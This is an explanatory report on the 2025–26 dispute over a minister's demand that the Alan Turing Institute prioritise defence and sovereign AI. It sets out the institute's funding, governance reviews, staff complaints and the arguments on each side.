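# The debate over turning the Alan Turing Institute into a defence-focused institute

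## The institute and its troubles before July 2025

The Alan Turing Institute, a mostly publicly funded research charity in London, is Britain's national centre for data science and artificial intelligence. In July 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told it to put defence, national security and "sovereign capabilities" (AI systems and skills that a country controls and can use without permission from another state or company) ahead of its other work, and linked its future funding to the change. The institute agreed in August to "step up" that work, as Times Higher Education reported in *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025). The debate since then has been over whether a minister should redirect a research charity in this way, and what happens to its civilian research if one does.

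### A charity on public money

The institute began as a proposal from the Council for Science and Technology, which wrote to the prime minister in 2013 to ask for a national centre for algorithms and data science. The 2014 budget set aside £42 million for the first five years. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), now part of the main public research funder, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), took charge of setting the institute up. Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford, University College London and Warwick joined EPSRC as co-founders and paid £5 million each. The institute opened in 2015 with its headquarters in the British Library, and added AI to its remit in 2017 at the government's request. Eight more universities joined in 2018: Birmingham, Bristol, Exeter, Leeds, Manchester, Newcastle, Queen Mary University of London and Southampton.

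The institute is a joint venture, legally both a registered charity and a company limited by guarantee, which has no shareholders. The Alan Turing Institute's *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025) lists only EPSRC and the five founding universities as legal Members, so the eight later partner universities have less formal say. A board of trustees sets the strategy and hires the chief executive. Members may nominate trustees, but the board appoints them. The board must have at least as many independent trustees as Member-nominated ones, and an independent trustee chairs it and holds a casting vote. EPSRC's representative advises the board but is not a trustee. This arrangement gives ministers no power to order the board to do anything.

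The dependence is financial. In spring 2024 EPSRC awarded the institute £100 million of core funding, meaning money that keeps the whole place running, as distinct from grants and contracts for single projects. Some press reports treat the £100 million as an annual sum. It covers five years, from April 2024 to March 2029, and rises by a million a year from £18 million to £22 million. The institute's accounts for the year to March 2025 put total income at £49.0 million, which breaks down like this:

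| Source of income, 2024-25 | £ million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Research councils (including £17.8m of core funding) | 22.7 | 46% |
| Subsidiary that runs the defence programme | 14.4 | 29% |
| Strategic and other research partners | 9.5 | 19% |
| Other trading, investments and donations | 2.4 | 5% |

So the core grant was a little over a third of income, but the institute depended on the state for much more than that. The Charity Commission's *Financial history* of the institute records £24.2 million of government grants and £12.9 million of government contracts for the same year, together about three-quarters of its income. The core grant also pays for rent, lawyers and IT, which project funders rarely want to cover. The institute ran a deficit of £9.2 million that year, after one of £8.8 million the year before. Its free reserves were £11.1 million, against a minimum of £9.2 million,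 which it equates to six months of operating costs. On those figures, it could not have continued for long in its existing form without the core grant. The award also came with a halfway review, which UKRI carried out in 2026.

Most of the academics who lead the institute's research are employed by universities. Its March 2023 strategy, *Turing 2.0*, counts well over 500 researchers in its community, each linked with a university. The institute itself employed an average of 433 people in 2024-25, many of them in support and operations. A professor who became a Turing fellow or led a programme kept the university post and often gave the institute no more than a couple of days a week, according to *How not to build an AI Institute* (2025), a hostile essay based on interviews with insiders, funders and civil servants. (A widely copied version is credited to Alec Muffett, who reposted it on his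 blog. The author is more likely Alex Chalmers, an editor at the magazine Works in Progress who criticised the institute again in August 2025.) The arrangement gave the institute access to people it could not have afforded to hire, but left it with few researchers whose careers depended on it.

### Turing 2.0 and the defence work that already existed

*Turing 2.0* was an attempt to narrow the institute's work by organising its research around three "grand challenges": health, the environment and sustainability, and defence and national security. Both civilian areas had substantial projects. The institute was developing FastNet, a machine-learning model for weather forecasts, with the Met Office. It was also supporting Cambridge researchers on Aardvark, which replaces the whole forecasting process with a single AI model and can run on a desktop computer. In health, a team created more than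 3,800 digital replicas of individual patients' hearts to study how the heart's electrical properties vary with age, sex and obesity.

Defence was therefore an official priority more than two years before Kyle's letter, and the programme was older than the strategy. The programme's partners were the Ministry of Defence, its Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and, more recently, the security service MI5. Singapore's defence research organisation, DSO National Laboratories, paid for a separate collaboration worth about £1 million in 2024-25. The main programme runs through a wholly owned subsidiary, Turing Innovations Limited, with its own team and research agenda. The subsidiary's income of £14.4 million was almost as large as the core grant, but it spent nearly all of this on its own work, leaving a surplus of £0.3 million.

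Three centres did much of the research. The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, which the institute launched in 2022, publishes policy studies on subjects such as open-source intelligence and disinformation. The Defence Artificial Intelligence Research centre, which Dstl funds, dates from January 2023. The Alan Turing Institute's *Annual Report 2023–24* describes two playbooks, written with the American research corporation MITRE, on "red teaming", which means attacking an AI system to find its weak points. The AI for Cyber Defence Research Centre works on automated defence of networks. In 2024-25 the institute added a mission to protect critical infrastructure. One project in that mission is a tool that imitates the control systems of a power grid or a waterworks so that malware will reveal what it was built to do.

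The defence programme was also growing quickly, and the institute's income was shifting towards defence well before a minister asked it to move in that direction. Charity Commission figures show that trading income, where the accounts record the defence money, rose from £3.2 million in 2020-21 to £15.6 million in 2024-25. Government grants fell from £35.0 million in 2021-22 to £24.2 million in 2024-25.

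### What the critics wanted

Few people who looked closely at the institute thought it was working as it should, but they drew very different conclusions. The first and harshest came in June 2023, when the former prime minister Tony Blair and the former Conservative leader William Hague argued in a report on British AI policy that the institute had "demonstrably not kept the UK at the cutting edge" (quoted in Times Higher Education, *Blair and Hague urge creation of new national AI laboratory*, 2023). They wanted to wind down its functions and create a new national laboratory in its place, a "Cern for AI" that would reduce the country's reliance on Google DeepMind.

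The next review, EPSRC's *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024), recommended reforming the institute and funding it properly. A panel led by Nick Jennings, vice-chancellor of Loughborough University, interviewed about sixty people for it during 2023. Two of the panel's seven outside members worked for Dstl, one of the defence programme's funders. The panel found strong evidence of high-quality research and praised several projects, including an AI system for air traffic control and the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security. It mainly criticised the institute's governance. The founding agreement drew trustees into operational decisions and gave each of them a veto, which slowed the institute down, and the founding universities kept that power after they had stopped contributing core funding.

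The panel set four conditions for further core funding: a new governance structure, a clearer account of what *Turing 2.0* would achieve, a plan for carrying it out and a five-year financial plan. It also criticised the funder for single-year grants, which had kept the institute from planning ahead, and asked for at least £15 million a year for at least five years. The £100 million award exceeded that minimum.

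Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute governance ‘not fit for purpose’* (2024) described the institute's governance more harshly than the auditors who worked alongside the panel. The auditors rated governance "moderate" and considered it a good system with room for improvement. They gave a lower rating, "limited assurance", to the handling of grant money, because inconsistent timesheets meant the institute could not show that the staff costs it charged to some projects matched the hours worked.

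The EPSRC review panel wanted a national institute to be independent and impartial, and it asked funders and government to say clearly whether they expected advising government to be one of the institute's main jobs. It also warned of a possible tension between defence partnerships and responsible innovation. It backed all three grand challenges without ranking them.

*How not to build an AI Institute* appeared a year later and blamed the universities. By its figures, the five founding universities paid in £5 million in 2019 and received £9.8 million in grants, while the eight newer partners paid £8 million and received less than £4 million. That imbalance had largely gone by 2024-25, when the founders received about a quarter of the £14.6 million that the institute gave out in grants. The largest recipient was Exeter, which had joined in 2018. The essay also describes the founders' veto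 as current, although the institute had adopted new articles of association in February 2024.

Its charge that the institute missed the rise of large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, is harder to answer. According to the essay, the institute's output did not mention them until early 2023. Senior researchers replied that the models had surprised the whole world, but the essay's counterargument is that national newspapers were covering OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019. The institute could have told the government that such models were coming, even though, with around £50 million a year, it was probably never going to build a rival to ChatGPT.

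The essay's evidence on service to government is more mixed. A former official recalled waiting 18 months for a Covid analysis that a competent team could have finished in one. Departments also told the 2024 review that the institute was too slow, but the review praised a Covid data laboratory that the institute ran with the Royal Statistical Society. Most of the essay's sources are anonymous, so the individual stories are hard to check.

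The essay described the security programme as the institute's one area of strength, partly because it was the least academic. It argued for keeping the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, perhaps as a sister to the government's AI Security Institute, and said that ethics work could go to think tanks and health research to universities with hospitals. This was close to a case for a defence focus, made a few months before Kyle's letter.

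### Staff revolt and the first cuts

To carry out *Turing 2.0*, the institute hired four senior academics, all men, as directors of science and innovation. In March 2024 about 180 staff signed a letter expressing serious concern about its approach to diversity. In October it opened a redundancy consultation that affected around 140 of its 440 staff. In December, 93 employees wrote to the board saying they had no confidence in the executive leadership. They complained of poor decisions, a lack of accountability, unclear direction, the redundancies and the gender balance in senior roles.

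These cuts began more than eight months before the demand for a defence focus, and they had other causes. Jean Innes, chief executive since July 2023, wrote in the 2024-25 report that the institute had to concentrate on fewer projects, in line with its board's new direction and EPSRC's conditions, one of which required a plan showing which activities would stop. The state therefore contributed to the cuts through the 2024 review, but at that stage it was asking for focus without specifying defence. The deficits also added pressure.

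The institute employed an average of 433 people in the year to March 2025, down from 438 the year before, although some staff already had notice of compulsory redundancy. The number of projects fell faster. A press report from spring 2025, which Slashdot reposted as *Alan Turing Institute Plans Revamp in Face of Criticism and Technological Change*, said the institute would shut or offload almost a quarter of its 101 projects and was considering job cuts. The annual report later listed 78 projects as closed, spun out or completed, a broader count because it includes projects that had simply finished. That spring, the institute planned to concentrate on defence, the environment and health, without ranking them.

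## The minister's demand and the case for a defence focus, summer 2025

### What Kyle asked for

Kyle addressed his letter to the institute's chair, Douglas Gurr, and Politico first reported it in early July. The government had just committed to a Nato target of spending 5% of national income on defence and security by 2035, and its defence review had called for a rapid shift towards autonomy and AI. Its earlier position on the institute had been softer. On 19 May the science minister, Patrick Vallance, told the House of Lords that the institute had four themes: health, the environment, defence and security, and fundamental AI. He praised the defence work in particular, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Science and Innovation* (2025), but did not say that it should come first.

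Kyle wanted the institute to "prioritise its defence, national security and sovereign capabilities", according to the BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence*. UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute must be rebuilt from ‘ground up’, says think tank* reports that he asked for defence and security projects to form "a core" of its activities, and for closer ties with the defence and intelligence communities.

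Kyle was harsher about the institute's other work. Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention* quotes him as writing that this work "would need to be reoriented to support this renewed focus" and to strengthen Britain's sovereign AI. Taken literally, this meant that a health or climate project could survive only by serving defence or sovereign AI. Yet he also wrote that the institute should keep the money it needed to "deliver Turing 2.0", the strategy in which health and the environment rank alongside defence. These positions are hard to reconcile, and ministers were still stating both in November.

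Kyle also expected new leadership. In the letter, he asked for an executive team with "a relevant background and sector knowledge to lead this transition", according to Villegas (2025) in *Technology secretary demands national AI institute focus on defence*.

The minister said that for three years the government would hold the institute's research funding from defence and national security at its current level, place more defence and security staff inside the institute and give it new research problems. Further government investment would depend on "delivery of the vision" in the letter, and the longer-term funding might come up for review in 2026. Because the offer included no increase and the defence programme had little money to spare, the institute would have to use its core grant or find another funder to do much more defence research.

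Some accounts of the letter went further than its wording. The BBC's *Staff fear UK's Turing AI Institute at risk of collapse* reported that Kyle had threatened to withdraw the institute's funding, and staff read the letter that way too. The condition makes this a reasonable inference, but Kyle wrote that funding should continue for now and might change later, and the £100 million award already came with a halfway review. Alex Chalmers went further in an article for the opinion site UnHerd (2025), writing that Kyle had told the institute to "shutter the vast majority of its research programs" and giving online safety and health inequality as examples of work that Kyle thought it should not be doing. Neither of Chalmers's claims matches the sentences the press quoted from the letter.

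The government described Kyle's demand to the institute more mildly. Feryal Clark, a junior technology minister, told parliament on 10 July that Kyle had "proposed a shift in its remit" and that the institute, as an independent organisation, was handling the realignment internally. Her answer appears in *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute* (2025) on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records.

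### What the institute accepted

Gurr and the chief executive, Jean Innes, replied on 15 August and accepted the priority. They wrote that the institute had a duty to use its abilities to protect the country at a "time of national need". They promised stronger relationships with the defence, security and sovereign AI communities "at executive and board level". They had also set up a working group of government officials and institute staff, which had identified some first areas of work, according to the technology news site The Stack.

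Gurr and Innes also kept some civilian research. Times Higher Education reported that work on the environment and healthcare would continue where it could support the government's missions and the interests of philanthropic and private funders. Gurr said that defence should not be the "sole focus", according to the BBC's *UK's Turing AI Institute responds to staff anger about defence focus*. Kyle had wanted non-defence work to support the new focus. Gurr and Innes's condition was much looser, because the Labour government's missions include the health service and clean energy, so a project on heart disease could meet it without having anything to do with defence.

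They did not mention any change of management, but Innes resigned a few weeks later. Three days after the reply, a spokesperson told The Stack that the institute would close, complete or spin out a "significant number" of projects and reinvest in its new priorities.

The day before the reply, Chalmers had written that Gurr and Innes were playing the government off against EPSRC until interest faded, and that both had told staff they had no plans to change the institute's focus. The reply's wording contradicted him, but it left room for so much civilian work that it did not commit the institute to any particular amount of change.

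In three answers to Parliament between September and November 2025, ministers did not say what share of the institute's budget, or how many of its projects, would go to defence. On 3 September Vallance told the Lords that there was a plan for the institute to deliver AI for government missions, and he named defence, climate and healthcare (Parallel Parliament, *Open Artificial Intelligence Service*, 2025). In a written answer on 18 September, by which time Liz Kendall had replaced Kyle, he described Kyle's proposal as a shift to national security, defence and sovereign capability, and said the government was working with UKRI and the institute to deliver it (Parallel Parliament, *Alan Turing Institute*, 2025). At the end of October a member of the Lords asked how the government would protect the institute's non-defence research. Baroness Lloyd, replying for the government on 12 November,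 repeated Kyle's proposal and added that defence was one of three grand challenges (also in Parallel Parliament).

### Arguments for accountability and focus

Kyle acknowledged that the institute was independent, but wrote that it had to give citizens value for money because it relied on public funding. This was his most general argument, and Vallance had made much the same one in May, when he told the Lords that the core grant gave the government "a clear responsibility" to see that the institute was run well.

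This argument is a good reason to expect results from the institute, but not to choose defence, since a minister who cared most about hospitals could make the same argument. It also leaves open who should give the instructions. Chalmers sympathised with Kyle's aim but did not think ministers could give them. He said that under the 2017 higher education law, the government approves UKRI's strategy but cannot then interfere in funding decisions, and the current strategy ran until 2027. He expected EPSRC to avoid even appearing to respond to political pressure. If Chalmers was right about the law, Kyle had put a condition on money he did not directly control.

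Ministers also applied the principle unevenly. They claimed a say over what the institute researched and what kind of people led it, but left it to look into complaints about its own management. In September a peer asked Vallance about staff complaints concerning the institute's finances and leadership. He replied in an answer on Parallel Parliament that the institute was independent and responsible for dealing with complaints itself, and that UKRI had passed an anonymous whistleblowing complaint to the institute without investigating it. The 2024 review had mainly criticised the institute's governance, where the case for outside pressure was arguably stronger.

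In his written answer of 18 September, Vallance also argued that the institute had made some progress but needed to move from "a broad portfolio of projects toward a more focused model". A few weeks after Kyle's letter, the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, had called for the institute to be "dismantled and rebuilt from the ground up", arguing that it had fallen behind the frontier of AI research and spread itself too thinly across subjects from health to ethics, UKTN reported. The think tank wanted to replace the whole board of trustees, giving priority to leaders from AI, defence and start-ups, and to appoint a chief executive with defence experience. Ben Johnson, who co-wrote the report, said the government had finally acknowledged what many people in AI already knew.

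The think tank also accused the institute of ignoring defence and national security, which is very hard to reconcile with the size of its defence programme. The complaint that the institute's work was too broad is fairer, but it would justify any single mission, not defence in particular. Blair and Hague started from a similar judgement in 2023 and proposed a "Cern for AI" rather than a defence institute.

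The institute was also narrowing its work before Kyle wrote. According to the BBC, its chief scientist, Mark Girolami, said in April that it would take forward only 22 of 104 projects, a far deeper cut than the one-quarter reduction the press had reported that spring. Anyone who mainly wanted fewer projects was already getting them. The broad portfolio had also produced some work that ministers liked. When a former trustee asked Vallance in May about the institute's role in preparing public servants for AI, Vallance cited the weather forecasting system Aardvark as a recent success.

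In November, Anthony Finkelstein, a former chief scientific adviser for national security, warned that concentrating British research spending too much could lose a "penumbra" of technologies that national security would need. He also counted the social and behavioural sciences among Britain's advantages over rival states. His evidence, recorded in the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy's *Oral evidence* (2025), was about research spending in general, not the institute. If he is right, some of the institute's work that looked like a distraction might have been useful for defence.

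### Arguments for defence in particular

Kyle wrote that the institute should do research that companies and individual universities cannot or would not do. Secret work fits that description well. A university department that depends on open publication is badly placed to work on classified data, and a company may see little profit in a tool that only an intelligence agency would buy. Most departments would also struggle to get the embedded staff and research problems that Kyle offered. His criterion therefore favours defence, but it does not exclude other subjects. A national weather model built with the Met Office could also qualify, and Gurr and Innes repeated the criterion almost word for word in the same reply in which they kept environmental and health research.

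The Alan Turing Institute's work also overlaps somewhat with that of the AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. When Clark explained in July how the two differed, she called their work complementary and described the Alan Turing Institute's job as research, training and informing public discussion. That distinction gets harder to maintain as the Alan Turing Institute moves further into security.

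Chalmers argued that the defence programme was the best thing the institute had. He said that people who work in AI respected it more than they did the rest of the institute, and that it had succeeded because it was separate, hired non-academics and dealt directly with the national security agencies. He also thought the institute might lose disillusioned defence staff if it gave in to employees protesting about cuts to their own projects.

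This argument supports a defence focus more directly than the others, but the evidence for it is mainly the programme's reputation. Chalmers probably also wrote the anonymous essay that praised the programme earlier in the year, so the two pieces should not count as independent support. The 2024 review had praised both security and civilian projects. Chalmers's explanation of the programme's success also partly undermines his conclusion. If the programme succeeded because it had its own staff and a customer who knew what it wanted, the institute could have tried running its health research the same way.

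The remaining argument is that Britain needs AI of its own for its security. Kyle called stronger AI capabilities "critical" to national security. Louis Mosley, who runs the British arm of the American data company Palantir, told the BBC that Britain was in "an AI arms race against our adversaries" and should put all its resources into staying ahead. Palantir has supplied software to Britain's armed forces, so Mosley had a commercial interest in military AI. His argument also supports more military AI regardless of who makes it. Chalmers argued for British control, saying the country should do its own research on drone autonomy, electronic warfare and sensors so that it relies less on foreign laboratories and contractors.

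A lot depends on what "sovereign" means, which the government had not settled. Finkelstein told the joint committee that the national security strategy did not define clearly enough the sovereign capabilities Britain needed. Nigel Shadbolt, an Oxford computer scientist, told the committee that sovereign capability in AI includes being able to understand, test and govern systems as well as build them. When a member asked what Britain should focus on, he started with health data. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records that in October the technology minister Kanishka Narayan listed healthcare and computing alongside defence as areas where Britain had a strategic edge. The institute also used the term broadly. Think Digital Partners' *New Turing programme aims to harness AI for national priorities* (2025) describes its plan to build "sovereign capability for environmental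 forecasting". If sovereignty is defined this broadly, it is a reason to keep much of the institute's civilian work.

Chalmers's narrower claim about drones and sensors supports a defence mission, but it is less clear that the institute was the right place for one. He cited a select committee's finding that few of the Ministry of Defence's AI projects had got past small experiments and into use by the armed forces. He thought a well-funded defence technology institute outside government could help. But Blythe Crawford, a retired air commodore whom the institute's board had commissioned to advise it on defence, told the joint committee that the ministry had designed its buying process for aircraft carriers, tanks and planes. He said bureaucracy had been the main obstacle when his teams tried to get new equipment to Ukraine quickly. If Crawford is right, more research at the institute would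 produce more experiments that the ministry would still struggle to put into service.

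## The case against, from staff, academics and peers, summer to winter 2025

Several of the most prominent critics of the defence focus objected to letting one subject dominate a national institute because a minister wanted it to, not to defence research itself. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who co-chairs parliament's all-party group on AI, said that such a focus was not "inherently problematic", according to Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* (2025). *How to reform a National AI Institute?* (2025), a blog post that dismissed the plan as "asset stripping", said the defence programme had "always been strong". Staff also complained to the Charity Commission in summer 2025, but mainly about how the institute's leaders spent money and treated people.

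The blog post, dated 23 July, is unsigned. Its author is probably Jon Crowcroft, a Cambridge computer scientist who was involved with the institute from 2014, before it opened. The post uses "we" when describing the institute's work. *Ten Years of Turing* (Crowcroft, 2025), the slides for a talk that December, praises much of the same research, and both texts misspell the weather model Aardvark as "Aardvaak". This doesn't prove that Crowcroft wrote the post, but it is a good reason not to count the post and the slides as independent sources.

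### One subject for a national institute

An employee who had consulted colleagues told Times Higher Education that a single focus was "too narrow". The employee said that AI is useful for many national priorities and that a national institute should work on that scale. Clement-Jones thought it "extraordinary" to make defence virtually the institute's only field and called this "a perversion" of its original mission.

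In October the institute's chair, Douglas Gurr, said he agreed with Kyle about defence but that environmental and health projects would continue, according to the BBC's *Turing AI Institute boss denies accusations of 'toxic internal culture'*. Staff had some reason to doubt how long this would last. At a meeting after the chief executive, Jean Innes, resigned in September, Gurr and other leaders reportedly said that health and environment work might continue with money from outside government. They later said the institute had to focus on the government's priorities. If civilian research had to find its own funders, the core grant would presumably go mostly to defence.

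The employee's argument is stronger against a single priority than against narrowing in general. One institute of this size can't necessarily pursue all of AI's uses, and the 2024 review had backed a strategy with three grand challenges. Crowcroft favoured a wider range. In his slides he counted four challenges and asked "Why only 4?", since finance and other fields had always wanted the institute's help. The Institute of Science and Technology, a professional body, also wanted a broader approach. It said in August that funding individual projects fell short of what British AI needed, and asked for coordination across sectors and more teaching of AI and its ethics.

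The blog post's argument for breadth is that nobody can predict where useful ideas will come from. Physicists at CERN created the Web, and the BBC's request for a cheap computer led to the chip designer ARM. But these examples were picked after they had succeeded, so they don't help a funder decide how many subjects to support. The post is more convincing about the institute's research engineers, a shared team who worked across its projects and carried tools from one field to another. Their work on secure systems for sensitive data was useful in both finance and healthcare. A defence institute would probably want such methods too, but would have fewer fields to get them from.

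Critics accused the institute of missing large language models. Crowcroft writes in his slides that Edinburgh lost the chance to build the first one a decade ago because of the cost of storing a few terabytes of web pages. He may be overstating what Edinburgh could have built, because Google researchers didn't publish the design behind today's models until 2017. If he is right, though, small budgets contributed to the institute's failure, as well as a lack of focus.

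### Staff, data and money

The same post gives the most detailed warning about the effects of secrecy. It predicted that the majority of staff "will not be allowed to work here" if the institute turned to defence, because Britain has too few AI experts among its own citizens. Many of the remaining experts would find it easier to join technology companies, where salaries start at three or four times as much. Many visiting PhD students could no longer come. The institute would also lose data that owners cannot legally share with people who are unable to say openly how they will use it. The post said the resulting laboratory might be very good, "but no-one would know".

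The post gives no figures for how many employees were foreign nationals or how many jobs would need security clearance. Its predictions also assume that restrictions would cover the whole institute. In 2025 most of the defence programme ran through a separate subsidiary, and the institute published some of its security research. The damage would therefore depend on how far secret work spread beyond the subsidiary. Still, the warning is awkward for Gurr, who told the BBC that Britain's two special things were its talent and its data sets. According to the post, a defence institute would struggle to get both.

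The author also expected the institute to lose "a large fraction" of its other income. The post says that banks, drug companies and other commercial partners kept returning and paid about £1 million a year each. Research partners provided about a fifth of the institute's income, although some of them were public or defence bodies. Losing much of that money would conflict with another demand in Kyle's letter, that the reforms "should lead to reduced dependency" on government funding from 2026-27 (Civil Society, *Commission assesses restructure concerns at Alan Turing Institute*, 2025). The main customers for British defence research are government bodies, so the institute probably could not put defence first and also rely less on the state unless defence companies or foreign governments paid for much more work.

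The post also raises the question of duplication, asking why the government did not already have such a laboratory in Cheltenham, where GCHQ is based, given how much money the agencies have. Gurr accepted that the institute's defence work was "not exclusive" to it, but said it had a long record in the field and was responding to a request at a time when the world felt more dangerous. This is a reasonable case for doing more defence research, but it doesn't explain why other research should become less important.

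### The public policy programme

The clearest early loss was in research on government and ethics. In May 2018 the Alan Turing Institute announced a programme on data science and AI for public policy, led by Helen Margetts, a former director of the Oxford Internet Institute (Oxford Internet Institute, *OII’s Professor Helen Margetts to lead new programme*, 2018). The programme helped public bodies use AI and looked at AI's effects on the public. For example, the Alan Turing Institute's *Impact* page describes a children's manifesto, published before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, that called for better education about AI.

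Margetts and her co-director, Cosmina Dorobantu, both quit in July 2025, the month Kyle's letter became public. The BBC, which called their programme successful, did not report their reasons. The institute had already been cutting projects for months, so the timing does not show that they left because of the letter. Both later moved to the London School of Economics, as did the programme's director of AI governance, who had led the institute's work on the AI Standards Hub (LSE, 2026).

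Clement-Jones was worried about this before Kyle wrote. In May he asked the science minister, Patrick Vallance, whether the institute would keep a leading role in advising on AI ethics, regulation and standards. According to the transcript on Parallel Parliament, Vallance listed the institute's research themes without saying yes or no, and later mentioned that it still had the AI Standards Hub. By September, Clement-Jones was arguing that Britain needed a body to give "dispassionate advice" on the ethical use of AI, especially as the government was "dragging their heels" on regulation. He doubted that anyone could easily restore that role once the institute had lost it.

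On 3 September a member of the Lords asked what assessment the government had made of the programme's possible closure and its effect on the institute's charitable mission. Vallance's written answer of 19 September, published by Parallel Parliament, did not mention the programme. He wrote that the institute was concentrating on fewer projects after the 2024 review and was handling its consultations internally. The review had recommended that the government say clearly whether advising it was one of the institute's main jobs, but Vallance did not address this in his answer. The institute's leaders allegedly told staff that month that ministers were not interested in digital society and policy.

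Vallance gave a better reply in a Lords debate on 3 September (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Lord Brennan of Canton had asked about businesses that create digital clones of their employees. Vallance said the government's AI Security Institute tested new models for risks, but such broader questions were "beyond what happens inside government". He said the work the Alan Turing Institute had started was important for that reason, and he was pleased that many of the people who had led it were moving into academic posts where they would continue it.

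This is a good answer to the fear that the research would stop. Universities may even suit the research better. Chalmers, who supported a move to defence, thought the institute "often seemed to get lost in highly politicized ethics debates". The answer is weaker against Clement-Jones, who wanted a national body with the job of advising government. A professor at LSE can publish the same findings, but a government department can more easily ignore inconvenient findings from one professor than from a national institute. Vallance's point about the limits of work inside government also supports keeping some of this work at an independent national institute.

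### A minister's influence over a charity

The institute is a research charity, so its trustees must use its resources for its charitable purposes and judge for themselves what serves those purposes. A funder may attach conditions to its money, and the trustees may accept them if the work still serves those purposes. Kyle could therefore ask for more defence research, and the board could agree, particularly as the institute had done such research for years.

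The legal duty here falls on the trustees. *Casework and registrations data* sets out the statutory objective of the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, to promote trustees' compliance with their legal obligations. The Commission has no corresponding role in policing ministers. A challenge to the defence focus under charity law would probably have had to show that the trustees had abandoned the institute's purposes or stopped using their own judgement. That would be difficult, because the institute depended so much on the core grant that trustees could reasonably decide that accepting Kyle's priority was better for the charity than risking closure. Their legal independence therefore gave them little protection against pressure from the funder.

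A government spokesperson defended ministers' involvement to Times Higher Education, saying that the institute was "heavily reliant on public funding" and so it was fair for ministers to have "some kind of input". Few people would object to that principle, but "input" understates telling the institute what to put first and what kind of people should run it.

Chalmers wrote in UnHerd that academics were already calling the letter an attack on their freedom, but did not name any of them. Crowcroft, in one of his slides, complains of "noisy side channels from government undermining research independence". He lists this just after the institute's five-year review, which he says came two years late and produced a badly ambiguous report. He does not mention Kyle or say when the interference happened, so he may mean earlier pressure that never became public.

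Crowcroft proposed long-term funding like that of Germany's Max Planck institutes and INRIA, France's computing institute. The Alan Turing Institute's five-year award, with its halfway review, gave ministers regular opportunities to apply pressure. Longer funding would reduce those opportunities, but it would also make it harder to fix an institute that was doing badly, as many people thought this one was.

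He also wanted the institute to "speak truth to power". As examples, he wrote that the growth of data centres in Britain was environmentally unacceptable and that autonomous weapons were unethical. He did not argue for either claim in the slides, but both conflict with government policy. Ministers were encouraging new data centres, and the defence review had called for a rapid shift towards autonomy in the armed forces. An institute whose main customer was the Ministry of Defence would find it hard to publish a report against autonomous weapons, even if its researchers thought the evidence supported one. The 2024 review had warned of a tension like this, and a defence focus would make it worse.

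### Bad management and the complaint to the Charity Commission

Clement-Jones also accused the government of using defence as "cover for broader institutional failure", which a new research priority would not fix. He had told the Lords in May that three of the four directors of science and innovation had resigned, as had the chief technology officer, after eight months in the job.

The word "cover" implies that ministers wanted to hide the problem, which is harder to believe because Kyle asked for new leadership in the same letter. Many of the institute's staff wanted it too. One employee told Times Higher Education that Innes's resignation "alone won't fix the Turing", because some board members and executives had been in their posts for years before she arrived. Other critics wanted the government to do more. Lord Fox, another Liberal Democrat, told the Lords on 3 September that the institute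 seemed to be "descending into chaos and internecine struggle" and asked what ministers were doing about it. Management was still a problem the next year, when UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* called for "significant change" and stronger accountability.

Staff took their own complaints about the leadership to the Charity Commission, and the Guardian and the BBC reported this in August. Around 50 of the institute's more than 400 employees had recently learned that they were at risk of redundancy, according to the Guardian's reporting, which Civil Society summarised. The complainants stayed anonymous because of what they called "a well-founded fear of retaliation". The BBC, which saw the complaint, said it listed eight issues. The main allegations were:

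- The leadership had misused public funds and made spending decisions without transparency, measurable outcomes or evidence that trustees had overseen them.
- The board presided over a culture of "fear and defensiveness".
- The institute was failing to deliver its charitable mission, and its public and private funders had serious concerns.
- Staff had raised these problems with Gurr and other leaders, who had taken "no meaningful action".

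In the complaint, staff said that Kyle's letter had triggered "a crisis in governance" and that losing the £100 million grant could lead to the institute's collapse. In the passages the BBC published, they blamed the threat to the grant on bad leadership and did not argue against defence research. They called the institute's 15 August reply to Kyle "performative" and told the BBC that "nothing has changed", which suggests that their main worry was not that the institute would do too much defence work.

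Chalmers wrote in UnHerd that the complaints came from staff whose projects had been cut, and that appeasing them would take the institute further from the government's goals. He may be right about some of their motives, but he gave no evidence of who had written an anonymous complaint. Even if it came from staff who were about to lose their jobs, its criticism of the institute's spending could still be correct.

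To rebut the complaints, the institute relied on investigations that outsiders could not examine. It said that an independent investigation of the earlier anonymous complaint, which UKRI had passed on to it, had found no concerns. Ministers told parliament that UKRI had received the response to an independent review, according to Parallel Parliament. In October, Gurr told the BBC that a third party, which he did not name, had independently investigated every concern and found "no substance". In August the institute had said that it had not seen the complaint to the Charity Commission, so it is unclear whether the investigators had the full list of eight issues.

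The regulator had not finished its own work when Gurr said this. It first assessed the concerns, and by early September it had opened a regulatory compliance case, as Civil Society's *Alan Turing Institute CEO resigns amid government pressure* (2025) reported. The whistleblowers, who were still on staff in October, told the BBC that the institute's reputation was "in tatters" and that its new direction was "the same words under a new heading".

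The Charity Commission closed its case in March 2026. It gave the trustees formal advice but did not open a statutory inquiry, its most serious form of investigation. The advice is hard to reconcile with Gurr's claim that the concerns had no substance, because a regulator would have little reason to give formal advice if it had found nothing to correct. But the Commission would probably have opened an inquiry if it had found strong evidence that the leadership had misused public funds.

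## What the institute became, and what it meant for the universities, autumn 2025 to December 2026

### New leaders and fewer projects

Jean Innes resigned as chief executive on 27 August 2025, twelve days after she and the chair, Douglas Gurr, had accepted Kyle's priority. The date comes from the Alan Turing Institute's annual report, and the news came out in September. Innes said that the reorganisation she had led was ending and it was "the right time for new leadership", according to Computer Weekly. Kyle's request for executives with a relevant background and the staff complaints had probably weakened her position, but her statement was only about the reorganisation. Times Higher Education's *Head of troubled Alan Turing Institute to step down* reported that she would stay until that work finished later in the year. By the end of October Kyle had become business secretary, so other people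 would have to carry out the change he had demanded.

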